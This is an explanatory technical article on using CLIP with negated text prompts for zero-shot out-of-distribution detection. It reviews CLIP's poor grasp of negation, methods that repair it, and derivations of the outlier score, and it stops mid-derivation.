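# Negated text prompts for zero-shot out-of-distribution detection with CLIP, and why they can fail

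## How does CLIP detect unfamiliar images, and why add prompts that say "not"?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a model from OpenAI that measures how well a piece of text describes an image. Given a photograph and a list of class names, it returns the name that matches best, even when none is correct. For example, if the list is "dog", "cat" and "horse", it labels a photograph of a brick wall as one of those animals. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying images that belong to no class on the list. Since 2021, researchers have built many OOD detectors on top of CLIP. Some add text that denies a class, such as "this is not a dog", and treat a good match with that text as a sign that the image is unfamiliar.

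### How CLIP compares an image with text

CLIP has two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of 512 or 768 numbers in the versions relevant here), and the text encoder turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both from scratch on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet. Each step of this contrastive training takes N images and their N captions (N was 32,768), computes the similarity between every image and every caption, and adjusts the encoders to raise the similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the N² − N mismatched ones.

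The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$s(x,t)=\frac{I(x)\cdot T(t)}{\|I(x)\|\,\|T(t)\|}$$

Here $I(x)$ is the image vector and $T(t)$ is the text vector. A cosine can be anywhere from −1 to 1, but CLIP's values fall within a narrow range. *NegRefine* (Ansari, Wang and Xiong, 2025) gives the example of a daisy photograph with a similarity of 0.319 to "daisy" and 0.262 to "pinwheel".

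To turn such numbers into probabilities, CLIP divides them by a temperature $\tau$ and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each number and divides it by the total over all K classes:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

A small temperature magnifies differences in similarity. At $\tau=0.01$, the lowest value that Radford and colleagues allowed during training, the odds for the photograph above are about 300 to 1 in favour of "daisy" over "pinwheel", compared with 1.06 to 1 at $\tau=1$.

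This is enough to classify images without training a classifier. The user writes each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", and CLIP picks the class with the highest probability. Using the template raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, because the captions in CLIP's training data are rarely single words. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images.

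### What counts as an outlier

The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) with introducing the term "out-of-distribution detection". For an ordinary classifier, the distribution is that of its training images. This definition makes little sense for CLIP, because its 400 million training images from the web will include almost anything a user might call unfamiliar. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines the known classes as those the user lists, and an outlier as an image that belongs to none of them. If the list is "dog, cat, horse", an image of a wolf is an outlier even if CLIP's training data contained many wolves. If the user adds "wolf" to the list, the image is no longer an outlier.

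A detector gives each image a familiarity score and rejects images that score below a threshold. Researchers usually report its performance as AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the probability that a random known-class image scores higher than a random outlier, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. FPR95 is the share of outliers that pass when the threshold is set to let 95% of known-class images pass.

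Suppose 95% of known-class images score at least 0.60, and ten outliers score 0.91, 0.84, 0.77, 0.65, 0.58, 0.52, 0.44, 0.37, 0.30 and 0.12. The threshold is then 0.60, and the detector wrongly accepts the first four outliers as known, so FPR95 is 40%. A lower FPR95 is better. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, which can hide how a detector behaves at the one threshold its user has to pick.

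The difficulty of the task depends heavily on the outliers. A wolf is a near outlier for the list above because it closely resembles a dog, while a brick wall is a far outlier. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) take this distinction from Winkens and colleagues (2020) in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They report that with CIFAR-100 as the known set (tiny photographs in 100 everyday classes), the best earlier detectors reached an AUROC close to 99% on photographs of house numbers, but about 85% on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include automobiles and trucks.

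Fort and colleagues also tried to separate CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images by eye, treating the ten CIFAR-10 classes as known, and got about 96%. Part of the remaining error comes from the labels. CIFAR-10 has a "truck" class and CIFAR-100 has a "pickup truck" class, and some images could belong to either.

### Scoring familiarity from the known names alone

The simplest CLIP detector uses nothing beyond the known class names. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, call it maximum concept matching (MCM), and most later papers use it as their baseline. The score is the highest softmax probability over the known classes:

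$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x)=\max_i\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

The table works this out for three photographs. The similarities are invented, though roughly in CLIP's real range.

| Photograph | "dog" | "cat" | "horse" | MCM at τ = 1 | MCM at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.354 | 0.9996 |
| Wolf | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.351 | 0.9990 |
| Brick wall | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.334 | 0.422 |

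At $\tau=1$, which is the default of Ming and colleagues, every score sits just above one third, because similarities this close together barely move the exponentials. Only the order matters for detection. To a good approximation the score at this temperature equals

$$\frac{1}{K}\left(1+s_{\max}-\bar{s}\right)$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the mean similarity over the known classes. In other words, MCM measures how far the best class stands above the average one.

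The brick wall gets a low score because all three names fit it about equally badly. The wolf is much more like a dog than like a cat or a horse, so one name stands out, and its score is close to the real dog's. The wolf's weaker similarity to "dog" (0.27 against 0.30) hardly helps to tell the two apart, since the softmax depends only on differences between similarities. Subtracting 0.03 from all three of the dog's similarities would not change its score. The softmax divides all the probability among the known classes, with no option for "none of these".

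The softmax improves detection. When Ming and colleagues used the highest cosine alone, average FPR95 with the 1,000 ImageNet classes as known rose from 42.74% to 69.08%. They also prove that if every outlier's similarities, apart from the highest, lie close together, then above a certain temperature the softmax score accepts no more outliers than the plain cosine does. For a test with 100 known classes, they estimate that temperature at about 0.65, which is below their default of 1. But the theorem doesn't limit how many outliers either score accepts.

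The invented wolf example somewhat understates how well MCM works. In one real test with ten known classes and twenty similar classes as outliers (including dog against wolf), MCM had an AUROC of 98.71% and an FPR95 of 5.00%. Small differences in score are enough when they are consistent and the list of known classes is short. Detection is harder with longer lists, even when most outliers are unlike the known classes. Averaged over the same four outlier collections, MCM's FPR95 was 0.33% with 10 known ImageNet classes, 2.60% with 20, 32.58% with 100 and 42.74% with all 1,000.

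### Giving the outliers a class of their own

The natural remedy for a list that contains only known classes is to add other options. Fort and colleagues did this in 2021, before MCM, in what Miyai and colleagues count as the first zero-shot CLIP detector. They added the names of the outlier classes to the list, ran the softmax over all the names, and used the total probability of the known names as the familiarity score. With CIFAR-100 as known and CIFAR-10 as outliers, this raised AUROC from 69.49% with the known names alone to 94.68%. For the house numbers, adding the single word "number" raised AUROC from 93.05% to 99.67%. However, the method requires naming the outliers in advance, and someone who can do that has little need of a detector.

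Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP*, tried to get around this by generating names for the unfamiliar classes. Their system, ZOC, adds a text generator trained on a large set of captioned photographs. For each test image, the generator proposes the 35 most likely words at each position in a caption, and ZOC adds these to the known names in the softmax. This can work even when the right word is missing. In one example, the generator never produces "boat" for a picture of a boat, but the other words still draw enough probability away from the known classes for ZOC to flag the image as unfamiliar.

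ZOC averaged an AUROC of 91.0% over five small benchmarks, against 87.3% for CLIP's highest softmax probability alone. It still often accepted tractors as known because they resembled "school bus" and "go-kart", and koalas because they resembled "orangutan" and "German shepherd". ZOC also does poorly when there are many known classes. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes as known, Ansari and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 75.24% for ZOC and 86.04% for MCM. Miyai and colleagues suggest that the generator may fail to find useful candidates among so many known classes. Ming and colleagues point out that nothing stops the generator from proposing words that overlap with the known names.

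A pseudo-outlier class is an extra class that stands in for the unseen outliers. Suppose we add one to the table above as a fourth text, with a similarity of 0.31 to the wolf and 0.25 to the dog. At $\tau=0.01$ the known classes together keep 1.8% of the wolf's probability and 99.3% of the dog's, so the detector now separates them easily. The new text has to match the wolf better than "dog" does, or the detector will still accept the wolf. It also has to match the dog worse than "dog" does, or the detector will reject real dogs.

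Apart from generating names for each image as ZOC does, there are four main ways to build such a class:

- A handwritten negated prompt, such as "this is not a dog", goes through CLIP's ordinary text encoder like any other sentence.
- A "no" text encoder is a second text encoder that researchers train specifically to embed negated prompts, which is the approach of CLIPN, from *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* (2023).
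- Learned negative prompts are trained token vectors, with no readable wording, meant to match images outside a class.
- Negative labels are names of things outside the known classes, such as "wolf", which serve, in the terms of *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), as an approximation of the true outlier labels.

Negated prompts such as "This is not a dog" are appealing because users can write them quickly for any list of classes, without guessing what the outliers will be. In an early attempt, reported in an appendix, Fort and colleagues used "the opposite of" plus each known name as the extra classes, and detection got worse. AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 was 61.37%, which is above chance but below the 69.49% reached using the known names alone. With the two sets swapped, it was 71.89%, compared with 89.17% for the known names alone. These results are weak evidence about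 better wordings, because they cover only one phrase, tested on very small images, and "the opposite of a dog" is an unnatural caption.

### What "zero-shot" permits

Papers in this field use "zero-shot" for methods with very different amounts of training. Miyai and colleagues define a method as zero-shot if it uses no images of the known classes in training or at test time. Such a method may still train on auxiliary data and process the class names in any way. A method that uses a few labelled images of the known classes is few-shot.

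Handwritten negated prompts meet this definition. So does CLIPN, whose extra training uses CC-3M, a general collection of captioned images. Learned negative prompts mostly do not, because the usual methods train them on images of the known classes. (The survey's overview table lists one of them, NegPrompt, under both headings, but its text discusses it as few-shot.) Negative labels meet the definition in their original form, which needs only a dictionary. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) places them in the zero-shot setting for the same reason. A newer variant, *TINS* (2026), does not meet the definition because it picks its labels using sampled training images from each known class.

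*Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) objects that CLIPN trains on a large amount of outlier data from CC-3M, against the rules of the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark. For the test with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, those rules allow only the ImageNet training images. This is nearly the reverse of the survey's definition, which forbids images of the known classes and permits all others. The objection is partly fair, because a general web collection probably does contain pictures of things that are later used as outliers. But the same is probably true of CLIP's own 400 million training pairs, and nobody disqualifies CLIP for it. The survey's definition is more useful here because it depends on whether a user must supply only the class names or also photographs of those classes.

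Even a zero-shot detector needs a threshold. FPR95 is measured at the threshold that 95% of known-class images pass, but a user who has no known-class images cannot find that threshold directly.

### The usual test and its outliers

Most papers take the 1,000 classes of ImageNet (ImageNet-1k) as known and draw outliers from four other collections: iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (both scenes) and Textures (surfaces and patterns). Ming and colleagues report these results for MCM with CLIP-B/16, the mid-sized model that most comparisons use:

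| Outliers | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 94.61% | 30.91% |
| SUN | 92.57% | 37.59% |
| Places | 89.77% | 44.69% |
| Textures | 86.11% | 57.77% |
| Average | 90.77% | 42.74% |

Miyai and colleagues point out that the outliers in this test are semantically far from the known classes, which may make them easy to tell apart. A detector can therefore score well on average here and still accept most wolves.

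The test has a second flaw: many of its supposed outliers actually show one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Ansari and colleagues cite an earlier hand check of random samples in which this was true of 59.5% of the images from Places and 25.6% of those from Textures. They found 26.2% for SUN themselves. Only iNaturalist was nearly clean, at 2.5%. A detector that correctly accepts one of these mislabelled images is marked wrong, so differences of a few points on Places or SUN deserve little weight. The mislabelled images may also partly explain why MCM does worst on Textures, which ought to be easy.

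NINCO is a cleaner set of outliers, intended as a more reliable test for ImageNet-1k. On it, Ansari and colleagues measured an AUROC of 74.34% for MCM and 67.96% for ZOC. At the usual threshold, MCM accepted 79.33% of the outliers and ZOC accepted 78.67%. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), another cleaner set, takes its outliers from ImageNet's own validation set. They are photographs that ImageNet's makers collected under one of the 1,000 class names, but whose certified label is none of them.

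## Does CLIP understand the word "not", and can it be taught to?

A negated prompt can only work if CLIP matches "this is not a dog" more closely with an image of a wolf than with an image of a dog. Unmodified CLIP often does the opposite, because the noun affects the match much more than the "not" does. Since 2022, several groups have retrained or extended CLIP to handle negation better. The resulting models score higher, but mostly on tests that are quite different from out-of-distribution detection.

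### Adding "not" to a prompt

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Negative Prompts*, tested CLIP on a photograph of an elephant. Given the texts "a photo of an elephant" and "a photo of a dog", CLIP assigned them probabilities of 1.00 and 0.00. The probabilities did not change when the researchers put "not" in front of both texts, so CLIP scored the false text "not a photo of an elephant" above the true text "not a photo of a dog".

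In a second example, neither starting text described the picture accurately. CLIP assigned a probability of 0.71 to "a photo of a dog" and 0.29 to "a photo of a cat". When Nie and colleagues added "not" to the cat text alone, its probability rose to 0.66. They infer that CLIP is sensitive to the word but doesn't fully understand it. However, if the picture shows neither animal, "not a photo of a cat" is an accurate description and its higher probability is correct, so the example only shows that "not" has some effect.

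In these two pictures, adding "not" had a smaller effect than changing the noun. If Nie and colleagues used CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01, their probabilities imply that "not" raised the cat text's similarity to its picture by about 0.016. The elephant probabilities round to 1.00 and 0.00, so the similarities of those two texts must differ by at least 0.053, at least three times as much.

A detector also has to compare the same text across different images. Here too, Nie and colleagues found that CLIP matches "not a photo of a cat" more closely to a photo of a cat than to a photo of a tiger. *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* reports a similar check with one picture of a dog and one of a cat. Two groups of prompts said that the dog or the cat was present, and two said that it was absent, using phrases such as "without" and "not having". CLIP failed to match the pictures with the right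 groups.

### NegBench, a larger test

Hand-picked examples can't show how often CLIP fails. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) built NegBench, a benchmark of about 79,000 examples from photographs, videos and chest X-rays. For each picture, they list some things that are present and some that are absent but plausible. COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, has labels for 80 kinds of object, so for its pictures they choose absent objects that often appear alongside the present ones. For pictures without such labels, a language model proposes absent objects and an object detector checks that they are absent. Templates turn the lists into captions, which a language model then rewords.

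The main test is a multiple-choice question with four captions. One COCO picture contains a person but no fork, and the options are, in short:

- a person but no fork (correct)
- a fork but no person
- a fork
- no person

Alhamoud and colleagues found that most of the CLIP-type models they tested scored at or slightly above 25%, the score expected from guessing. The best result was 39%, for OpenAI's CLIP on COCO. They report that larger versions of CLIP did no better, and neither did SigLIP and AIMV2, two newer encoders with different training methods.

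On VOC2007, a collection with 20 kinds of object, CLIP got 82% of questions right when the correct caption affirmed something, but only 3% when it denied something. A score of 3% is far worse than guessing, so the errors must be systematic. Suppose a photograph shows a dog and no cat, and the options include "This image does not include a cat" and "This image does not include a dog". A model that ignores "not" and matches nouns will choose the second, which is false. Alhamoud and colleagues found that most models often chose captions that wrongly deny something in the picture, a tendency they call affirmation bias. This is a problem for outlier detection, because "this is not a dog" has the same form as those captions.

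The exact scores are less certain than the pattern. An appendix table in the same paper lists CLIP's overall accuracy on COCO as 16.27% instead of 39%, without explanation. The difference may arise because NegBench has both templated and reworded versions of its questions. The table also weakens the claim about model size, since the largest CLIP model scored 32.14% on COCO and a small model from the same family scored 24.26%.

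For their medical test, Alhamoud and colleagues used chest X-rays that show lung opacity, a common finding. A control question asks whether the image shows lung opacity or a different condition. The negation question asks whether it "shows Lung Opacity" or "does not show Lung Opacity". Accuracy fell from the control question to the negation question by 15.8% for BioMedCLIP and by 33.2% for CONCH, two models with medical training. The CONCH result deserves less weight than the BioMedCLIP result because CONCH was built for pathology, which uses tissue slides, not X-rays.

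In *Know "No" Better*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on photographs of faces labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. They gave CLIP two texts for each attribute, such as "a photo of a person wearing glasses" and the same text with "not". Accuracy averaged 60.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. The same model picks the right ImageNet class out of 1,000 for 73.4% of images.

The weakness seems to lie mostly in how CLIP handles text. Alhamoud and colleagues also tested LLaVA, a chat model that uses CLIP's image encoder but processes text with a language model. LLaVA did much better on the same questions, so the output of CLIP's image encoder must contain a good deal of the information needed to answer them.

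### Why captions teach so little about negation

People rarely write captions about what a picture lacks. Park and colleagues counted negation words in LAION-400M, a public collection of 414 million captioned images that researchers use to train open versions of CLIP. They found them in only 0.70% of the captions, and in many of those the negation doesn't describe the picture. One caption, on a recipe for ribs, includes "You will NOT fail with this technique", and another is about changing a car battery "WITHOUT losing settings". OpenAI trained the original CLIP on a different collection, so the count is only indirect evidence about that model, but captions from the web are probably similar in this respect.

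Contrastive training makes the shortage worse. At LAION's rate, only about 230 of the 32,768 captions in each training step would contain a negation word. To learn what "not" means, CLIP would need to see "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass" as competing captions for the same photograph. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, point out that such pairs rarely appear in the same batch. The words "dog" and "grass" are usually enough to find the right caption, so CLIP can reach a low training loss while treating a sentence as an unordered bag of words.

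Sammani and colleagues argue that having only one vector per text and one per image also makes CLIP unreliable on negation. Better data might not fix this. A prompt like "not a dog" would be hard to represent because its vector should be far from those of dogs but close to those of wolves, brick walls and daisies, which are not close to each other.

### What the text encoder does with "no"

Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024), in *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, found that CLIP's text encoder doesn't simply discard the word "no", which was one possible explanation for all this. They used part of VALSE, a benchmark that pairs each picture with a true and a false caption. In that part, the two captions differ only in the negation, as in "There are giraffes" and "There are no giraffes". CLIP chooses the true caption about 69% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

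Their method is causal tracing. The text encoder has 12 layers, and each layer computes a vector for every position in the sentence. Quantmeyer and colleagues run the negated sentence through the encoder and save all these vectors. They then run the affirmative sentence, but replace the vector at one layer and one position with the saved one from the negated sentence. Let $S_c$ be the picture's similarity score with the true affirmative caption, $S_f$ its score with the false negated one, and $S_c^{*}$ its score with the affirmative caption after the replacement. The share of the effect of "no" that this one vector restores is

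$$\frac{S_c-S_c^{*}}{S_c-S_f}$$

For example, if the two captions score 25 and 22, and the replacement lowers the 25 to 23.5, that vector restores half of the effect.

In the first few layers, almost all of the effect is at the word "no". At layer 4 it moves to the last two positions of the sentence, and from layer 8 on it is concentrated in the last one, which CLIP uses as its summary of the whole text. Only 8% of the encoder's attention heads, the components that pass information between positions, attend noticeably more to "no" than to an ordinary word in its place. The most selective head is in layer 4, where the shift happens.

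So information about negation can reach the final text vector. But these tracing results come from only 153 of 490 caption pairs, the ones where CLIP was right by a clear margin. The attention heads behaved the same way when CLIP was wrong, so they can't explain its failures. Quantmeyer and colleagues found the object's size in the picture more informative. Accuracy on pictures that contain the named object rose to 85% when they kept only those where it fills at least a tenth of the image. Some errors that look linguistic may therefore happen because CLIP misses small objects.

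Sammani and colleagues found more evidence that the encoder registers negation. They took 4,000 COCO captions, had a language model negate each one, and trained a linear classifier on the text encoder's internal vectors to distinguish the original captions from the negated ones. At layer 4, the classifier was right at least 99% of the time in all three CLIP models they tried. The task is fairly easy, though, because the classifier only has to detect that a caption contains a negation, not identify what the caption denies.

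Alhamoud and colleagues, by contrast, plotted CLIP's final text vectors and found that "X" and "not X" captions overlap. The two findings are compatible because such a plot shows the directions in which captions differ most, and negation may make only a small difference along another direction.

### Retraining CLIP on negated captions

The first attempts to fix this changed CLIP's weights. Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2022) trained NegCLIP to tell a caption from an altered version of it. Sammani and colleagues write that this training included negation, but Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just What's There*, describe it as shuffling word order. Alhamoud and colleagues found that NegCLIP scored 28.6% on NegBench's COCO questions, below the original CLIP's 39.2%.

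CoN-CLIP, from Singh and colleagues (2024), trains on CC-Neg, a dataset that pairs each image with a true caption and a false one that denies something visible in the image. After training on about 188,000 of these images, CoN-CLIP picks the true caption 99.70% of the time. Park and colleagues object that the caption with the negation is always the false one in CC-Neg, so a model can get a perfect score by rejecting any caption that contains a negation word. CoN-CLIP seems to have learned something close to this. In the plots of Alhamoud and colleagues, it gives nearly the same vector to every negated caption, whatever the object, so a detector built on it could hardly distinguish "not a dog" from "not a cat".

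Park and colleagues therefore made training captions in which the negation is true. They used a language model to generate, from an image's caption, an object that could plausibly be in the picture. After a second model confirmed from the image that the object was absent, the language model added its absence to the caption. They also made captions from visual questions whose answer is "no", which cover actions and attributes as well as objects. They retrained only CLIP's text encoder on 229,000 captioned images from the two sources and named the result NegationCLIP. On the same part of VALSE, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 70.97% to 80.15%.

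Xu (2026) argues in *Omni-NegCLIP* that CoN-CLIP and NegationCLIP each learned half of the task. One half is rejecting captions that deny something present, which CC-Neg tests. The other is accepting captions that deny something absent. Park and colleagues' NegRefCOCOg benchmark tests this by giving the model a phrase with a negation and two image crops of the same kind of object, only one of which fits the phrase. Omni-NegCLIP trains on both halves at once by pushing images away from false denials and pulling them towards true ones, while keeping each caption apart from its negated version. Xu changes only the first six layers of the text encoder and its output layer, because the early layers learned negation better than the later ones when each layer was trained separately.

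His results for the smallest CLIP model are below. Guessing gives 50% in the first two columns. The last column measures how well each model finds COCO images from ordinary captions, as a check of general ability.

| Model | Rejects false denials (CC-Neg) | Accepts true denials (NegRefCOCOg) | Ordinary retrieval (COCO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 65.70% | 57.73% | 40.88% |
| CoN-CLIP | 99.70% | 55.23% | 41.72% |
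| NegationCLIP | 66.20% | 63.86% | 52.12% |
| Omni-NegCLIP | 99.60% | 64.55% | 48.90% |

Outlier detection needs both abilities, since "this is not a dog" has to match images of dogs poorly and images of wolves well. Omni-NegCLIP is the only model in the table that improves much on both. But the near-perfect scores in the first column come from the test with the shortcut, and on the second test even Omni-NegCLIP is wrong about a third of the time.

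Alhamoud and colleagues made the largest training set, with about 70 million captions. Retraining CLIP on negated captions raised its accuracy on the COCO questions from 39.2% to 47.3%, while a control retrained on the same image collection with its original captions fell to 34.7%. Training on multiple-choice questions as well as negated captions raised accuracy to 54.4%. These results are good evidence that missing data is part of the problem, but weaker evidence that the retrained model understands negation in general, because the best version was trained on the same kind of questions as the test and still got nearly half of the test questions wrong.

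### Repairs that leave CLIP's weights alone

Xiao and colleagues worry that retraining damages what CLIP already does well. Their system, CLIPGlasses, keeps CLIP as it is and corrects the similarity afterwards. One added module extracts the denied thing from the text, for example "dog" from "a sofa but no dog". Another estimates how strongly the text denies it, as a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. For texts that contain a negation, the corrected score is

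$$S = S_{\text{text}}-\lambda\,\max(S_{\text{denied}},0)$$

Here $S_{\text{text}}$ is CLIP's usual similarity between the image and the full text, and $S_{\text{denied}}$ is the image's similarity to the denied thing alone. In an invented example, an image of a sofa with a dog on it scores 0.30 for the full text and 0.24 for "dog", while an image of an empty sofa scores 0.27 and 0.14. With $\lambda=0.5$, the corrected scores are 0.18 and 0.20, so the empty sofa now scores higher.

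The correction is less likely to work when the text affirms nothing. Suppose an image of a dog scores 0.28 for "this is not a dog" and 0.30 for "dog", while an image of a brick wall scores 0.17 for both. At $\lambda=0.5$, the dog's corrected score is still higher, at 0.13 against 0.085. The wall scores higher only when $\lambda$ is above about 0.85. Xiao and colleagues found that plain "no" gets a higher $\lambda$ than softer phrases such as "may not be", but it is an open question whether that $\lambda$ is high enough for this kind of prompt.

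CLIPGlasses scored 96.56% on CC-Neg and 34.51% on NegBench's COCO questions, where CoN-CLIP scored 25.70%. Xiao and colleagues give no figure for unmodified CLIP on the COCO questions. Their figure for NegCLIP (10.20%) nearly matches the one in NegBench's appendix table, so the matching baseline for CLIP is probably 16.27%, not 39%. If so, CLIPGlasses improves a lot on unmodified CLIP.

Their concern about retraining has mixed support. Xiao and colleagues found that CoN-CLIP lowered ImageNet accuracy from 53.87% to 50.98%, while CLIPGlasses lowered it only to 53.28%. Park and colleagues, however, measured a small rise for CoN-CLIP, from 62.02% to 63.08%.

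Sammani and colleagues use the classifier that detects negated captions. Its weights define a direction inside the text encoder that points from ordinary captions towards negated ones. When a text contains a negation, they push its vector $h$ a little way in this direction $w$ (a vector of length 1) at every layer:

$$h \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,h+\alpha\,\|h\|\,w$$

The best setting was $\alpha=0.13$, and larger values began to distort the rest of the meaning. They tested this steering on 900 short queries, such as "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier", by searching 25,000 COCO images and using a multimodal language model to judge the results. The share of queries with a correct first image rose from 44.9% to 54.3%, compared with 53.1% for the retrained CLIP of Alhamoud and colleagues. With two smaller judges, the retrained model scored slightly higher on this measure, but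 steering scored higher with all three judges when they looked at the first five images.

On a second test, with only ten unusual queries such as "a book not made of paper", steering put a correct image first for eight queries and plain CLIP for six. It is still impressive that a method trained on 4,000 captions and no images can compete with one that needed millions.

### What retrieval scores leave out

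Many of these papers measure progress by retrieval. The model gets a query such as "a kitchen with no person in sight", and the score depends on whether the right image is among the first few results. Sammani and colleagues criticise this measure because the benchmark counts only one image as right. COCO has many empty kitchens, and a model gets no credit if its first few results show only the others.

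Retrieval scores can also improve without CLIP getting better at understanding negation. When Alhamoud and colleagues retrained CLIP on ordinary captions, the share of negated queries with the right image in the top five rose from 48.0% to 54.5%, even though accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell. Training with negated captions raised the share only a little further, to 57.8%. Most of the gain came from matching the rest of the query better.

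Sammani and colleagues propose asking a multimodal language model whether each returned image fits the scene and whether it contains the denied object. The table gives their results for the first image returned for each of NegBench's COCO queries, with the largest model as judge. The last column, which isn't in their paper, divides the second figure by the first.

| Model | Fits the scene | Fits and lacks the denied object | Share of fitting images that lack it |
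|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 47.2% | 40.3% | 85% |
| CoN-CLIP | 47.2% | 41.6% | 88% |
| NegCLIP | 62.0% | 53.1% | 86% |
| CLIP retrained by Alhamoud and colleagues | 49.9% | 43.8% | 88% |

Sammani and colleagues report that only NegCLIP is well ahead of the other models, and they credit its more varied training data. The last column suggests that its lead has little to do with negation. NegCLIP finds the right scene more often, perhaps because it trained on COCO captions, but its right-scene images lack the denied object about as often as plain CLIP's do. That rate is high for every model, probably because most pictures of a given scene lack the denied object anyway. So the new measure fixes the problem of unlabelled correct images, but it doesn't isolate negation either.

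These scores don't measure how well a repaired encoder would detect outliers, and Sammani and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues, and Xu report no test of that. Their queries and captions mostly affirm one thing and deny another, so the encoder can rely largely on the affirmed part for matching. "This is not a dog" contains only a denial. CLIPN's "no" text encoder, unlike these general repairs, was designed for outlier detection and tested on it.

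## What happens to the outlier score when negated prompts are added as classes?

Adding a negated prompt for every known class doubles the number of texts in the softmax, and the natural outlier score is the total probability of the negated prompts. How well this score works depends on where the text encoder places "this is not a dog" relative to "a photo of a dog". The encoder might produce the same embedding as without the negation, produce the exact opposite of the positive embedding, or represent the meaning of the negation perfectly. The derivations for these three idealised cases were worked out for this reference and are not published results, and the similarities in the examples are invented.

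Let $f$ be the image vector, $g_i$ the vector of the positive prompt for class $i$, and $n_i$ the vector of its negated prompt, all of length 1. The similarity to the positive prompt is $s_i=f\cdot g_i$. With K known classes, the outlier score is

$$U(x)=\frac{\sum_i e^{f\cdot n_i/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{s_i/\tau}+\sum_i e^{f\cdot n_i/\tau}}$$

Detectors that use negative labels compute the same kind of score. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) expresses it as the share of probability on the known class names, which is one minus the share on the negative labels.

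### If CLIP ignores the negation

Suppose that adding "not" moves every text vector by the same shift $d$, whatever the class, so that $n_i=g_i+d$. Each negated similarity is then $s_i+f\cdot d$. The factor $e^{f\cdot d/\tau}$ comes out of the sum over negated prompts, and the class similarities cancel:

$$U(x)=\frac{e^{f\cdot d/\tau}\sum_i e^{s_i/\tau}}{\left(1+e^{f\cdot d/\tau}\right)\sum_i e^{s_i/\tau}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-f\cdot d/\tau}}$$

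The right-hand side is the sigmoid of $f\cdot d/\tau$. The dog photograph from the earlier table has similarities of 0.30, 0.22 and 0.20 to "dog", "cat" and "horse", and the wolf has 0.27, 0.20 and 0.18. If $f\cdot d=-0.01$ for both, every negated prompt scores 0.01 below the matching positive prompt, and at $\tau=0.01$ the outlier score is 0.27 for both images. The dog's score would still be 0.27 if the known classes were "daisy", "pinwheel" and "school bus". Whether an image is an outlier depends entirely on the list of known classes, so a score that doesn't depend on the list can't detect outliers.

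In practice $f\cdot d$ varies from image to image, but this variation only reflects how well an image matches negated sentences in general. Any improvement it brings on a particular test is coincidental.

The shift caused by negation has a large common component, since Sammani and colleagues could tell ordinary captions from negated ones with a single linear direction inside the text encoder. But their classifier doesn't show that the rest of the shift is the same for every class. Fort and colleagues' early experiment with "the opposite of" is a more direct test because it used this same score. Complete cancellation with a constant $f\cdot d$ would have given an AUROC of 50%, but theirs was about 61% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, so some of the signal survived.

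The cancellation is only approximate, partly because CLIP rescales every text vector to length 1. If adding $d$ makes all the vectors 2% longer, the rescaling divides the negated similarities by 1.02, and the outlier scores become 0.17 for the dog and 0.18 for the wolf. If the vectors become 2% shorter instead, the scores are 0.40 and 0.38, and the dog looks more unfamiliar than the wolf. So the class similarities still have a small effect on the outlier score, but that effect can make either the wolf or the dog look more unfamiliar.

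A shift that differs between classes matters more. With $n_i=g_i+d_i$, the odds in favour of "outlier" are

$$\frac{U}{1-U}=\sum_i p_i\,e^{f\cdot d_i/\tau}$$

where $p_i$ is the ordinary softmax probability of class $i$ among the positive prompts. At $\tau=0.01$, "dog" has more than 99% of that probability for both photographs, so only the shift for "dog" counts. Suppose $f\cdot d_{\text{dog}}$ is −0.03 for the dog and −0.01 for the wolf. The outlier scores are then 0.05 and 0.27, which is a usable difference. All of it comes from the part of the negation that is specific to dogs.

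### If the negated text is the exact opposite

An encoder could instead place "not a dog" directly opposite "dog", so that $n_i=-g_i$ and the negated similarity is $-s_i$. A softmax over this one pair of prompts, which is how *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* computes its "no" probability, then gives

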